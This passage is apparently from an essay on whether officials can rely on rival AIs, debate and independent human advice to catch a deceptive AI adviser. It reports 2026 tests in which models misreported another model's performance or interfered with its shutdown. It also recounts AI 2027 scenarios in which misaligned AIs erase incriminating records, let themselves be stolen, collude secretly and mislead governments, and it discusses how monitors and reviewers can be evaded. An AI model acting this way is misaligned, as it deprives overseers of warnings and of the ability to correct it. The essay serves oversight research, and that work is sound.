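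The guarantee is much weaker if the models share a bias. Suppose all three also add 30 points to any treatment that leaves the dosing to an AI. No set of weights removes those points, and the best choice of c reduces the error only to 15. The doctor could then lose up to 30 points under the guarantee, the full size of the shared bias.

The result also assumes that an official can work out how well each model will serve her before she chooses, which would already solve much of her problem. The result does not cover binding deals among the advisers. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (2026), which examines a single misaligned adviser with no competitor, describes broad claims about equilibria with several advisers as delicate.

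Collina and colleagues tested how easily their condition is met. They had GPT-4.1 mini judge 1,000 ethical scenarios as an ordinary person would and treated its scores as the user's wishes. They then produced 100 imperfect advisers by rewording the instructions. The best weighted average of the 100 had about 52% less error than the best single adviser. When the target was real viewers' average film ratings, the reduction was about 71%. In opinion polls, a weighted average of language models' answers also matched people's opinions better than any one model did.

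These tests show that scattered errors can cancel out, and rewording a prompt is likely to produce errors of that kind. Systems that had all learned to favor less supervision would be a harder test. The simple average did badly, and for films it was worse than the best single adviser, so an official could not get the same benefit by weighting every model equally.

### Whether rival AIs would collude

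AIs with different aims might still agree to keep quiet about each other. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argued in 2019 and again in 2022 that people can prevent this even among superintelligent systems. He proposed using many systems with different training, giving them separate tasks, limiting communication between them and erasing their memories after each task. These measures make collusion hard because colluders have to find each other, settle on a plan and trust one another to keep to it.

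A plot also fails if any member reveals it. If each of ten AI checkers would independently report a plot 10% of the time, at least one would report it 65% of the time. Ten copies of one model would offer far less protection, because they would probably all make the same choice.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks such arrangements stop working once AIs are capable enough. In 2022 he gave the example of one AI that designs a machine and another that checks the design, each with its own secret aim. The designer could commit to sharing its eventual gains with any checker that approved the design. A checker that could verify this commitment by reasoning about the designer's code would have a motive to approve, even if the two had never exchanged a message. Yudkowsky says human-level minds could not make such a bargain because they could not verify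 the commitment.

Drexler and Yudkowsky therefore disagree mainly about systems well beyond human ability. For weaker systems, much depends on whether a government would keep to Drexler's conditions, and advising officials breaks most of them. The advisers answer the same questions, and officials want them to remember past conversations. The advisers can also communicate through the officials they advise. If one AI drafts the treasury secretary's emails and another summarises them for the defence secretary, the two can exchange messages even though no one has connected them.

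Some current models protect other models without any known bargain between them. In tests reported in 2026, researchers gave several leading models tasks that could lead to another model's shutdown. The models sometimes misreported the other model's performance or interfered with the shutdown, although nobody had told them to protect it. The situations were artificial, and the models may have been imitating loyalty from stories in their training data. But whatever the cause, an official who relies on one model to report another's faults has some reason for concern.

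In AI 2027, the bargain between Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 leads to a treaty. In 2029 the two AIs propose that the United States and China replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. Officials believe it will want both countries to flourish, but it carries out a compromise between the two AIs' own aims. The replacement is gradual, which discourages cheating. If one side broke the deal when the work was 30% complete, it would have to fight the new AI running on 30% of its own machines, as well as everything its opponent had.

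Gatlen doubts that the two AIs could manage this. DeepCent-2 is less capable, so it could hardly check whether Agent-5 was designing the successor honestly. Merging their aims might also take years, which would give humans time to become suspicious. He considers a lottery as an alternative. Suppose a fight had a 50% chance of destroying both AIs, a 40% chance of leaving Agent-5 in control and a 10% chance of leaving DeepCent-2 in control. If they instead drew lots, with an 80% chance for Agent-5 and 20% for DeepCent-2, and deleted the loser, each would double its chance of control. But neither could be sure that the loser had been deleted.

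His objections are stronger against a joint successor than against an agreement to stay silent. DeepCent-2 needs little trust in Agent-5 to start keeping quiet, because it can stay silent this month and still expose Agent-5 next month if it finds that Agent-5 has cheated it. That silence would be enough to deprive an official of a warning.

### Which adviser the official believes

A rival that speaks up still has to persuade the official. "AI safety via debate", a 2018 paper by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposes a method for this. Two AIs argue for different answers to a question, and a human judge picks the winner. The three hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie, so that honesty would be the winning strategy.

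Suppose one adviser tells the official that a weapons programme with 1,000 parts will cost $40 billion, and a rival tells her $50 billion. She can't check the whole budget, but she can ask each for the cost of the first 500 parts and the last 500, and they must disagree about at least one half. If she keeps splitting the disputed half, after ten rounds they will be arguing about the price of a single part, which an assistant can look up. An adviser that lied about the total must either contradict itself or defend a false price.

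Irving and his co-authors express this advantage in terms of complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve. A judge who can check a proof quickly can rely on a single untrusted adviser for problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check once supplied. With two perfect debaters, she could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that probably includes much harder problems, such as which player can force a win in certain board games.

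They also tried a simple experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw only six pixels of each image. It identified 59.4% of the digits when those pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9% when an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing them. Neither of these programs could fake a pixel, which probably helped the honest one considerably.

People also judge debates well when they can rely on some of the evidence. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had AI models debate questions about a story that the judges could not read. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate.

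The latest experiment with human judges removed this advantage. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used 100 pairs of true and false claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as the safety of "mirror life". Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated each pair in three turns of up to 100 words each. About half the judges began with a mistaken general belief about the topic. Across five experiments, 507 people took part.

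Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for an answer that might be true or false, accuracy did not meaningfully change (51.25% before, 48.75% after). Hearing a second side therefore helped people overcome false beliefs. But random guessing would have given 50%, and with about 100 people per experiment, 57.6% is not clearly better than that. An official who did as well as these judges would still side with the deceptive adviser more than 40% of the time.

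She could do better by asking several people to judge. When groups voted and gave more confident members more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Carro and colleagues also found that people who were highly confident after a debate were more often right. On related questions that the debate did not cover, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this gain was too uncertain to support their conclusion that the benefit carries over.

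The official might let another AI judge the debate for her. In the same experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but seems to have lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, and adding more AI judges did not significantly help. In panels of similar AI judges, outnumbered members yielded to the majority more often when they were right than when they were wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found a better result for weak AI judges in a test where a critic comments on a stronger model's answer. Whether an AI judge helps probably depends on the model and the task, so a government would need to test its own AI judges.

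Debaters may also choose positions that please the judge. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) measured models' opinions on subjective questions and then let them choose which side to argue. The models tended to choose the side that suited the judge, although they were more persuasive when they argued for their own opinions. An honest rival might therefore have a small advantage in a debate but avoid contradicting an official whose opinion it knew.

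In Carro's experiment, both debaters were copies of one model, but a rival that is months behind would have to out-argue a better debater. In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues estimated how often a weaker AI could successfully oversee one 400 Elo points stronger, a gap at which the stronger chess player scores about ten points for every one the weaker player scores. They estimated a success rate of about 52% in a debate game and 9% in a war game, and the rate fell further as the overseen system became stronger.

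A deceptive adviser that is much more capable than its rival can also build an argument with thousands of steps and one flaw that the rival cannot find. The rival may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but unable to identify the false step, so the official has nothing to check. Many policy questions never come down to a fact that can be looked up, such as a price or the depth of a harbour. Two advisers can argue for ten rounds about whether an enemy will back down without reaching such a fact.

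### Three rivals and two scenarios

In the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a rival exposes a deceptive AI. A whistleblower reveals that OpenBrain's model, Agent-4, may be misaligned. OpenBrain's two close American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, then merge, and the President orders Agent-4 and the merged company's model, Elara-3, to test each other.

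The Department of Energy isolates copies of Elara-3 and Agent-4 and gives each the other's complete memories and records. In a week they carry out hundreds of tests that would have taken people months to devise. Elara-3, which is aligned, grows more confident that Agent-4 is not. But Agent-4 has already removed the most incriminating evidence from its records, and it points out everything suspicious that Elara-3 has done. Human scientists find the results ambiguous.

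The White House orders OpenBrain to shut down every copy of Agent-4 anyway, because it decides that it cannot keep running an AI that is more likely than not to be misaligned. A rival adviser needs much less evidence to persuade an official who will act on a probability than one who insists on proof.

Meanwhile, Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself. The Chinese model Deep-1 studies the copy and learns what has happened, but it is misaligned too, so it secretly allies with Agent-4. Neither can seize power alone, which gives both a reason to keep their agreement. When Chinese researchers ask Deep-1 to help them interpret the American test results, it encourages them to doubt the findings.

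| Rival and deceptive AI | Does the rival detect the deception? | Does it tell the people it works for? | What do officials conclude? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCent-2 and Agent-5 | Yes | No, it makes a deal | The AIs are trustworthy |
| Elara-3 and Agent-4 | Yes | Yes | Agent-4 is probably misaligned |
| Deep-1 and Agent-4 | Yes | No, it joins Agent-4 | The American findings are doubtful |

All three rivals detect the deception, but only the aligned one reports it. The outcome therefore depends on at least one developer having built an honest system. Having more developers makes that more likely, but it also raises the chance that one of them builds a dangerous system. The scenario's main author says he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the team. Kokotajlo finds the scenario a bit too fast and too optimistic, though he says similar things often happen in the group's exercises.

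Even Elara-3's warning comes too late to contain Agent-4. Hackers take the copy in early October 2027, the memo leaks on 10 October, and the tests happen later that month. Agent-4 then spreads copies of itself around the world and offers its services to dozens of governments. In AI 2027, the safety researchers write their memo in September, and December is probably the last month when humans could have kept control. Officials therefore have about three months to consult a rival, and the only capable rival belongs to China.

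At the end of the multi-developer scenario, all three AIs make a deal to divide the resources of space. Elara-3 tells the White House everything, but Agent-4 and Deep-2 (formerly Deep-1) tell their host governments only about an accompanying arms control treaty. All three advise every country to keep to the treaty. A minister in India who consulted the three rivals would hear the same recommendation from each and would not know what they had agreed among themselves.

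### Small and large gaps in ability

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected in July 2025 that AI 2027 gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. In his view, a person facing a highly persuasive AI could have a slightly weaker AI of her own, running on her device and loyal to her, that analysed what she was hearing and warned her about manipulation.

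Such an assistant would meet several of the conditions. It would be present during the conversation, so she could not consult it too late, and it would have a reason to report deception because it would be on her side. But this assumes the assistant is loyal. In AI 2027, Agent-3 flatters its users even though nobody at OpenBrain intends it to. Buterin's proposal works best if building a loyal assistant of moderate ability is much easier than building a loyal superintelligence, which seems plausible but not certain.

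It also requires the second-best AI to be only slightly weaker than the best. Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, expects progress to become so fast that even a lead of a few months will produce a large gap in ability. Gatlen points out that this is hard to reconcile with the scenario itself, in which DeepCent stays close enough to OpenBrain to be worth bargaining with while the other American companies disappear. He expects those companies to keep up better, because they can learn from OpenBrain's released models and because there are too few top researchers for one company to expand quickly.

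Governments could also keep the gap small by slowing every developer down, as in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026). A three-month lead would then matter much less than it does in *AI 2027*, and officials would have years to consult rivals and learn which to trust. But slower progress alone would not give those rivals opposing interests.

The premise that the rival can detect deception is the one most likely to hold when the deceiver is only slightly more capable, provided that the rival has enough access to the other system, but it fails when the gap is large. The official can misjudge who is right even when the two advisers are equally capable. Carro's debaters were, and the judges still did little better than chance on questions where they could not check the evidence. If the official can reduce a question to facts she can check, her judgement should hold up until the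 deceiver is far enough ahead to hide the false step from its rival.

A rival's willingness to report depends much less on the gap in capability. Two equally capable AIs that both want less supervision have no reason to correct each other about it, and they may have more reason to bargain than unequal ones, since neither can expect to win a fight. Only very capable systems could make the sophisticated bargains Yudkowsky describes, but less capable ones could still stay silent. Even when a rival's model is as good as their own, officials can also fail to consult it in time because they have a favourite and nothing has gone wrong yet.

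## Keeping human advice separate from the AI's

An official who doubts that a rival AI would expose a deceptive one can still ask a person. But if the AI is much better at the job, the person's answer will usually be worse than the AI's, so it isn't obvious why she should ask for it.

### How much a weaker adviser adds

Suppose she wants to know how many months a construction project will take. The AI's estimates have a standard error of 1 month, which is roughly their typical error, and an unassisted human planner's have a standard error of 3. Both are right on average, and their errors are independent. The most accurate combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance (the standard error squared), so the AI's estimate gets nine-tenths of the weight and the planner's gets one-tenth:

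variance = 0.9² × 1 + 0.1² × 9 = 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9

The AI's estimate alone has a variance of 1, so adding the planner's estimate cuts the variance by 10% and the typical error by only 5%. If the official gives the planner's estimate more than a fifth of the weight, she will do worse than if she had ignored it. A simple average of the two estimates has a variance of 2.5.

The planner can even make decisions less accurate when the question needs a yes or a no. If the AI is right 90% of the time and humans 70%, with independent errors, the AI is right in 79% of their disagreements. An official who asks a second human to settle each disagreement will be right 86.8% of the time, slightly below the 90% she would get by following the AI.

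Doctors may already face this problem. According to Medical Economics, a trade magazine, OpenAI's o3 model put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. The medical reference service epocrates describes an article whose four authors think AI alone may soon perform five cognitive tasks in medical care better than either physicians or AI under physicians' control. Two of the four have commercial interests in care without doctors.

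### Using the human as an alarm

The planner is more useful for finding out whether the AI slants its estimates. Suppose the AI always takes one month off its estimates for projects that AI systems would manage. Nobody could notice this in a single decision, because the gap between the planner's estimate and the AI's has a variance of 1 + 9 = 10, so it typically varies by about 3.2 months by chance. But the average gap over n comparable projects has a standard error of √(10/n). After 40 projects this is half a month, so a one-month bias equals two standard errors, which is large enough to notice.

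An honest AI would produce a gap that large in that direction only about 2% of the time. But the slanted AI would produce one only half the time, because chance can also shrink the gap. The official would need about 80 projects to have an 80% chance of detecting the slant. If she asks three planners about each project and averages their answers, the bias reaches two standard errors after 16 projects, as long as the planners' errors are independent.

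If she later learns how long the projects took, she doesn't need the planners. Comparing the AI's estimates with the actual times shows the same bias at two standard errors after only four projects. Human estimates matter most for questions nobody will ever learn the answer to, such as how long a rejected project would have taken.

The test assumes that the planners are unbiased. If they overestimate the length of every project by a month, the same gap will appear even if the AI is honest. The official could check for this by comparing the gap on AI-managed projects with the gap on others, though she would need about 80 of each kind. Even then, planners who fear for their jobs may be pessimistic about AI-managed projects in particular.

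It also assumes that the government makes many comparable decisions and that the AI's bias stays the same across them. A government may build 40 similar roads, but wars are too few and too different from each other for this to work. The developer may also replace the model before the government has collected enough estimates, and the new model's bias could be different.

An adviser that slants only a few decisions can evade the test. If it shortens one estimate in 20 by five months, its average bias is a quarter of a month, and the official would need more than 600 projects to detect it. The slanted estimate wouldn't stand out much on its own, since an honest AI and a planner differ by at least five months about one time in nine. She could protect her most important decisions by asking more people. With nine independent planners, the random gap falls to about 1.4 months, and a five-month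 slant would stand out in a single decision.

### How human advice loses its independence

These calculations apply only to people who have not consulted the AI. A planner who drafts his memo with the AI may pass its answer back to the official, which is circular reporting. Just reading the AI's answer first may also influence him.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, on their own and with an AI's suggestion. On average they moved about halfway towards the suggestion, whether or not this improved their estimates, and time pressure seemed to strengthen the effect. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) found that people revising their own forecasts gave a weight of 0.65 to a company's AI and 0.55 to either a personal AI or a human expert, although these figures have wide margins of error. When they saw advice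 from both AIs, they gave their own forecast a weight of only 0.35.

A planner who would have said 12 months might therefore say 9 after reading the AI's estimate of 6, and the official would see only half of the disagreement between the planner and the AI. If planners always moved halfway, the 40-project test would still work, because the random differences would also be halved. But planners probably move further when the AI gives a good explanation, and a deceptive AI could save its best explanations for the estimates it had slanted.

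Advisers may also stop admitting that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that access to AI advice made people more confident and less willing to suspend judgement, even when the advice was wrong. In one experiment, access to the advice reduced the share of correct answers by about 18 percentage points. An official loses a useful warning if a planner who doesn't know the answer gives her a confident number instead of saying so.

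The AI can copy the human too. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI that gave 70 clinicians its diagnosis either before or after they had made their own. Clinicians were right 85% of the time when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, compared with 75% when they used conventional resources. But when the AI went second, it often echoed the clinician despite instructions to reason independently. The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* reports that, in a sample of cases, the AI's answer included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it went second and 3% when it went first. An official who wants two separate opinions should keep the planner and the AI from seeing each other's answers.

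### Losing the skill

People who use an AI every day may also get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. From then on, the appointment date determined whether the doctor had the AI's help. They compared unassisted colonoscopies from the three months before the change with unassisted ones from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval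 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so they had already learned to work without help. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *Fortune* that the result surprised Romańczyk, who suspected that over-reliance on the AI was part of the cause.

But something else may have changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and they performed almost twice as many colonoscopies as before. The largest falls were at the two centres that had started with the highest detection rates, and unusually high rates tend to fall anyway. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per patient hardly changed.

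The doctors' results with the AI are also puzzling, because they found adenomas in 25.3% of the patients they examined with its help, a lower rate than before they started using it. This difference may be chance, but busier clinics or different patients could also have lowered detection both with and without the AI. Budzyń and colleagues still found a decline in unassisted detection after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for every factor that might have affected it.

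A later Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it. Three of them got worse and three got better. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of patients before the AI period, 39.5% during it and 36.3% after it, but the difference between the before and after rates was not statistically significant.

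The two studies could both be right. The Polish doctors still had the AI on other days, but the Norwegians had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. They also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unassisted detection did not decline. An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls it reassuring. But doctors may improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, describes the evidence as inconsistent, and another review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats the Polish result as an early signal.

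A government that kept using its AI would resemble the Polish clinics more than the Norwegian ones. It would also have more trouble noticing a loss of skill. A doctor can learn from a laboratory whether the growth she removed was an adenoma, but a diplomat may wait years to learn whether he misjudged a foreign leader, or never find out.

### What each safeguard protects

People who write down their judgement before seeing the AI's have a record of what they thought without it. They also become harder to persuade. In an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists, those who recorded a provisional opinion first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask a colleague. An official who relies on a planner's estimate should therefore keep the first version, even if the planner later changes it, and may have to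 insist on another opinion herself.

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined a stricter procedure in which a human and an AI judge each case separately and a second human, who has not seen the AI's answer, breaks any tie. They used ten datasets containing more than 41,000 human judgements, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. In all ten, the procedure was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. When people who were shown the advice had disagreed with an AI that was right, they adopted its answer only 34% of the time, whereas the separate tiebreaker chose the right answer 71% of the time.

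The cases in which the AI was wrong matter more to an official who fears bad advice, and in those cases the procedure did about 12 points worse. People who disagreed with the AI's wrong answer kept their own answer 80% of the time, but the tiebreaker rejected the wrong answer only 47% of the time, apparently because some of the same cases were hard for both humans and AIs. The AIs' mistakes were unintentional. Tiebreakers might do better against a deliberate slant on an easy question, though a clever adviser would probably slant its advice on hard ones.

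Recording which AI system informed each memo helps the official avoid counting one opinion several times. The record shows her which memos she can fairly compare with the AI's advice, though it doesn't make any memo more independent. It has to cover reading the AI's answer as well as drafting with it, since an aide who has read the answer may be influenced by it even if he writes every word himself. If the ministry punishes people for using AI, they probably won't record it.

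A critic with different information can find what the AI left out. He might phone the builders, or visit the port and discover that its crane is broken. If he reads only the AI's summary of a file, his objections are limited to what the AI included.

Planting known errors tests whether reviewers are paying attention and still have the skill to find mistakes. Airports do this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags. A ministry could put a wrong figure into ten of the AI's memos over a year and count how many its reviewers caught. A reviewer who catches 90% of such errors has a 93% chance of finding at least eight of the ten, while one who catches half has only about a 5% chance. But a reviewer who can spot a wrong figure may still miss a slanted argument, which is harder to plant. Someone also has to remove the errors before a minister acts on them, and the AI must not know where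 they are, or it could help the reviewers pass.

### Sincere and assigned critics

An official could appoint somebody to argue against the AI, but experiments by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth suggest that this is less effective than hearing from someone who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one in which participants considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each read arguments that the researchers had written but presented as coming from other members of the group. In some groups, one member argued for a much higher award. Participants were told either that this was his real opinion or that the experimenter had asked him to play devil's advocate. His arguments were the same either way, but the devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for their original view.

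*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) then tested whether it helped to know what the devil's advocate really believed. Some groups knew that he agreed with the position he defended, some knew that he disagreed with it, and some didn't know what he believed. The study measured the number and quality of the solutions that participants proposed. The sincere dissenter did better than all three kinds of devil's advocate, including the one who believed what he was saying. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

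These experiments do not show that assigned critics are useless, because they measured people's ideas, not whether people reached correct decisions. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro compared two kinds of assigned dissent in 25 groups working on a complicated plan. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions than groups that used "dialectic inquiry", a structured debate between opposing positions, but took longer to finish.

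An AI told to attack its own recommendation is also an assigned critic. The official might do better to read the judgements her staff wrote before they saw the AI's answer, find someone whose own view differed from the AI's, and ask that person to argue for that view.

### The price of separate advice

A ministry that wants separate advice has to pay people whose estimates it expects to be worse than the AI's, and give them enough work to stay in practice. Berger and colleagues' procedure needs a second human in 20% to 49% of cases. Human involvement can also slow the work or make it worse. In AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, most people at OpenBrain can no longer contribute usefully by June 2027, and some do harm by micromanaging their AI teams. By September, the copies of Agent-4 work through a year of their own time every week, so waiting a week for a human memo would delay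 them by a year of that time.

The ministry can avoid some of the delay by having the planner write his estimate after the official has acted. The alarm still works as long as the planner has not seen the AI's answer or the result. If the ministry makes 400 comparable decisions a year, it could follow the AI immediately on all of them and then choose 40 at random for human estimates. It would need planners for only a tenth of the decisions, and the AI's answers could not depend on which ones were chosen, because the choice is made afterward.

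This does not work for decisions that the ministry can't reverse, such as letting AI-controlled weapons fire without a human order. For those, the ministry has to wait for the human advice, while a rival that follows its own AI can act at once. The rival gains from acting sooner only if its AI's advice is good, but a general who fears losing a war will not know whether it is. He may find it hard to justify waiting for a human planner who usually agrees with the AI and is usually wrong when they disagree.
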